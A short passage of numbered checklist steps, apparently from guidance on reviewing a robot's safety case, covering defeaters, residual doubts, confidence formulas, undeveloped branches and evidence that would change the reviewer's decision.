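7. Write one rebutting and one undercutting defeater for each major claim, and only then consult the seven categories for others.
8. Read the defeaters that the team dismissed. The number it resolved is not important.
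9. Add up the residual doubts, and check that someone with the authority to do so has accepted each one.
10. If the case includes a confidence figure, find out which formula produced it and whether the sub-claims fit that formula.
11. List the undeveloped branches, and check that the restrictions on the robot would keep people safe if those claims were false.
12. Write down what evidence would change your decision, and ask the team whether it has looked for any.
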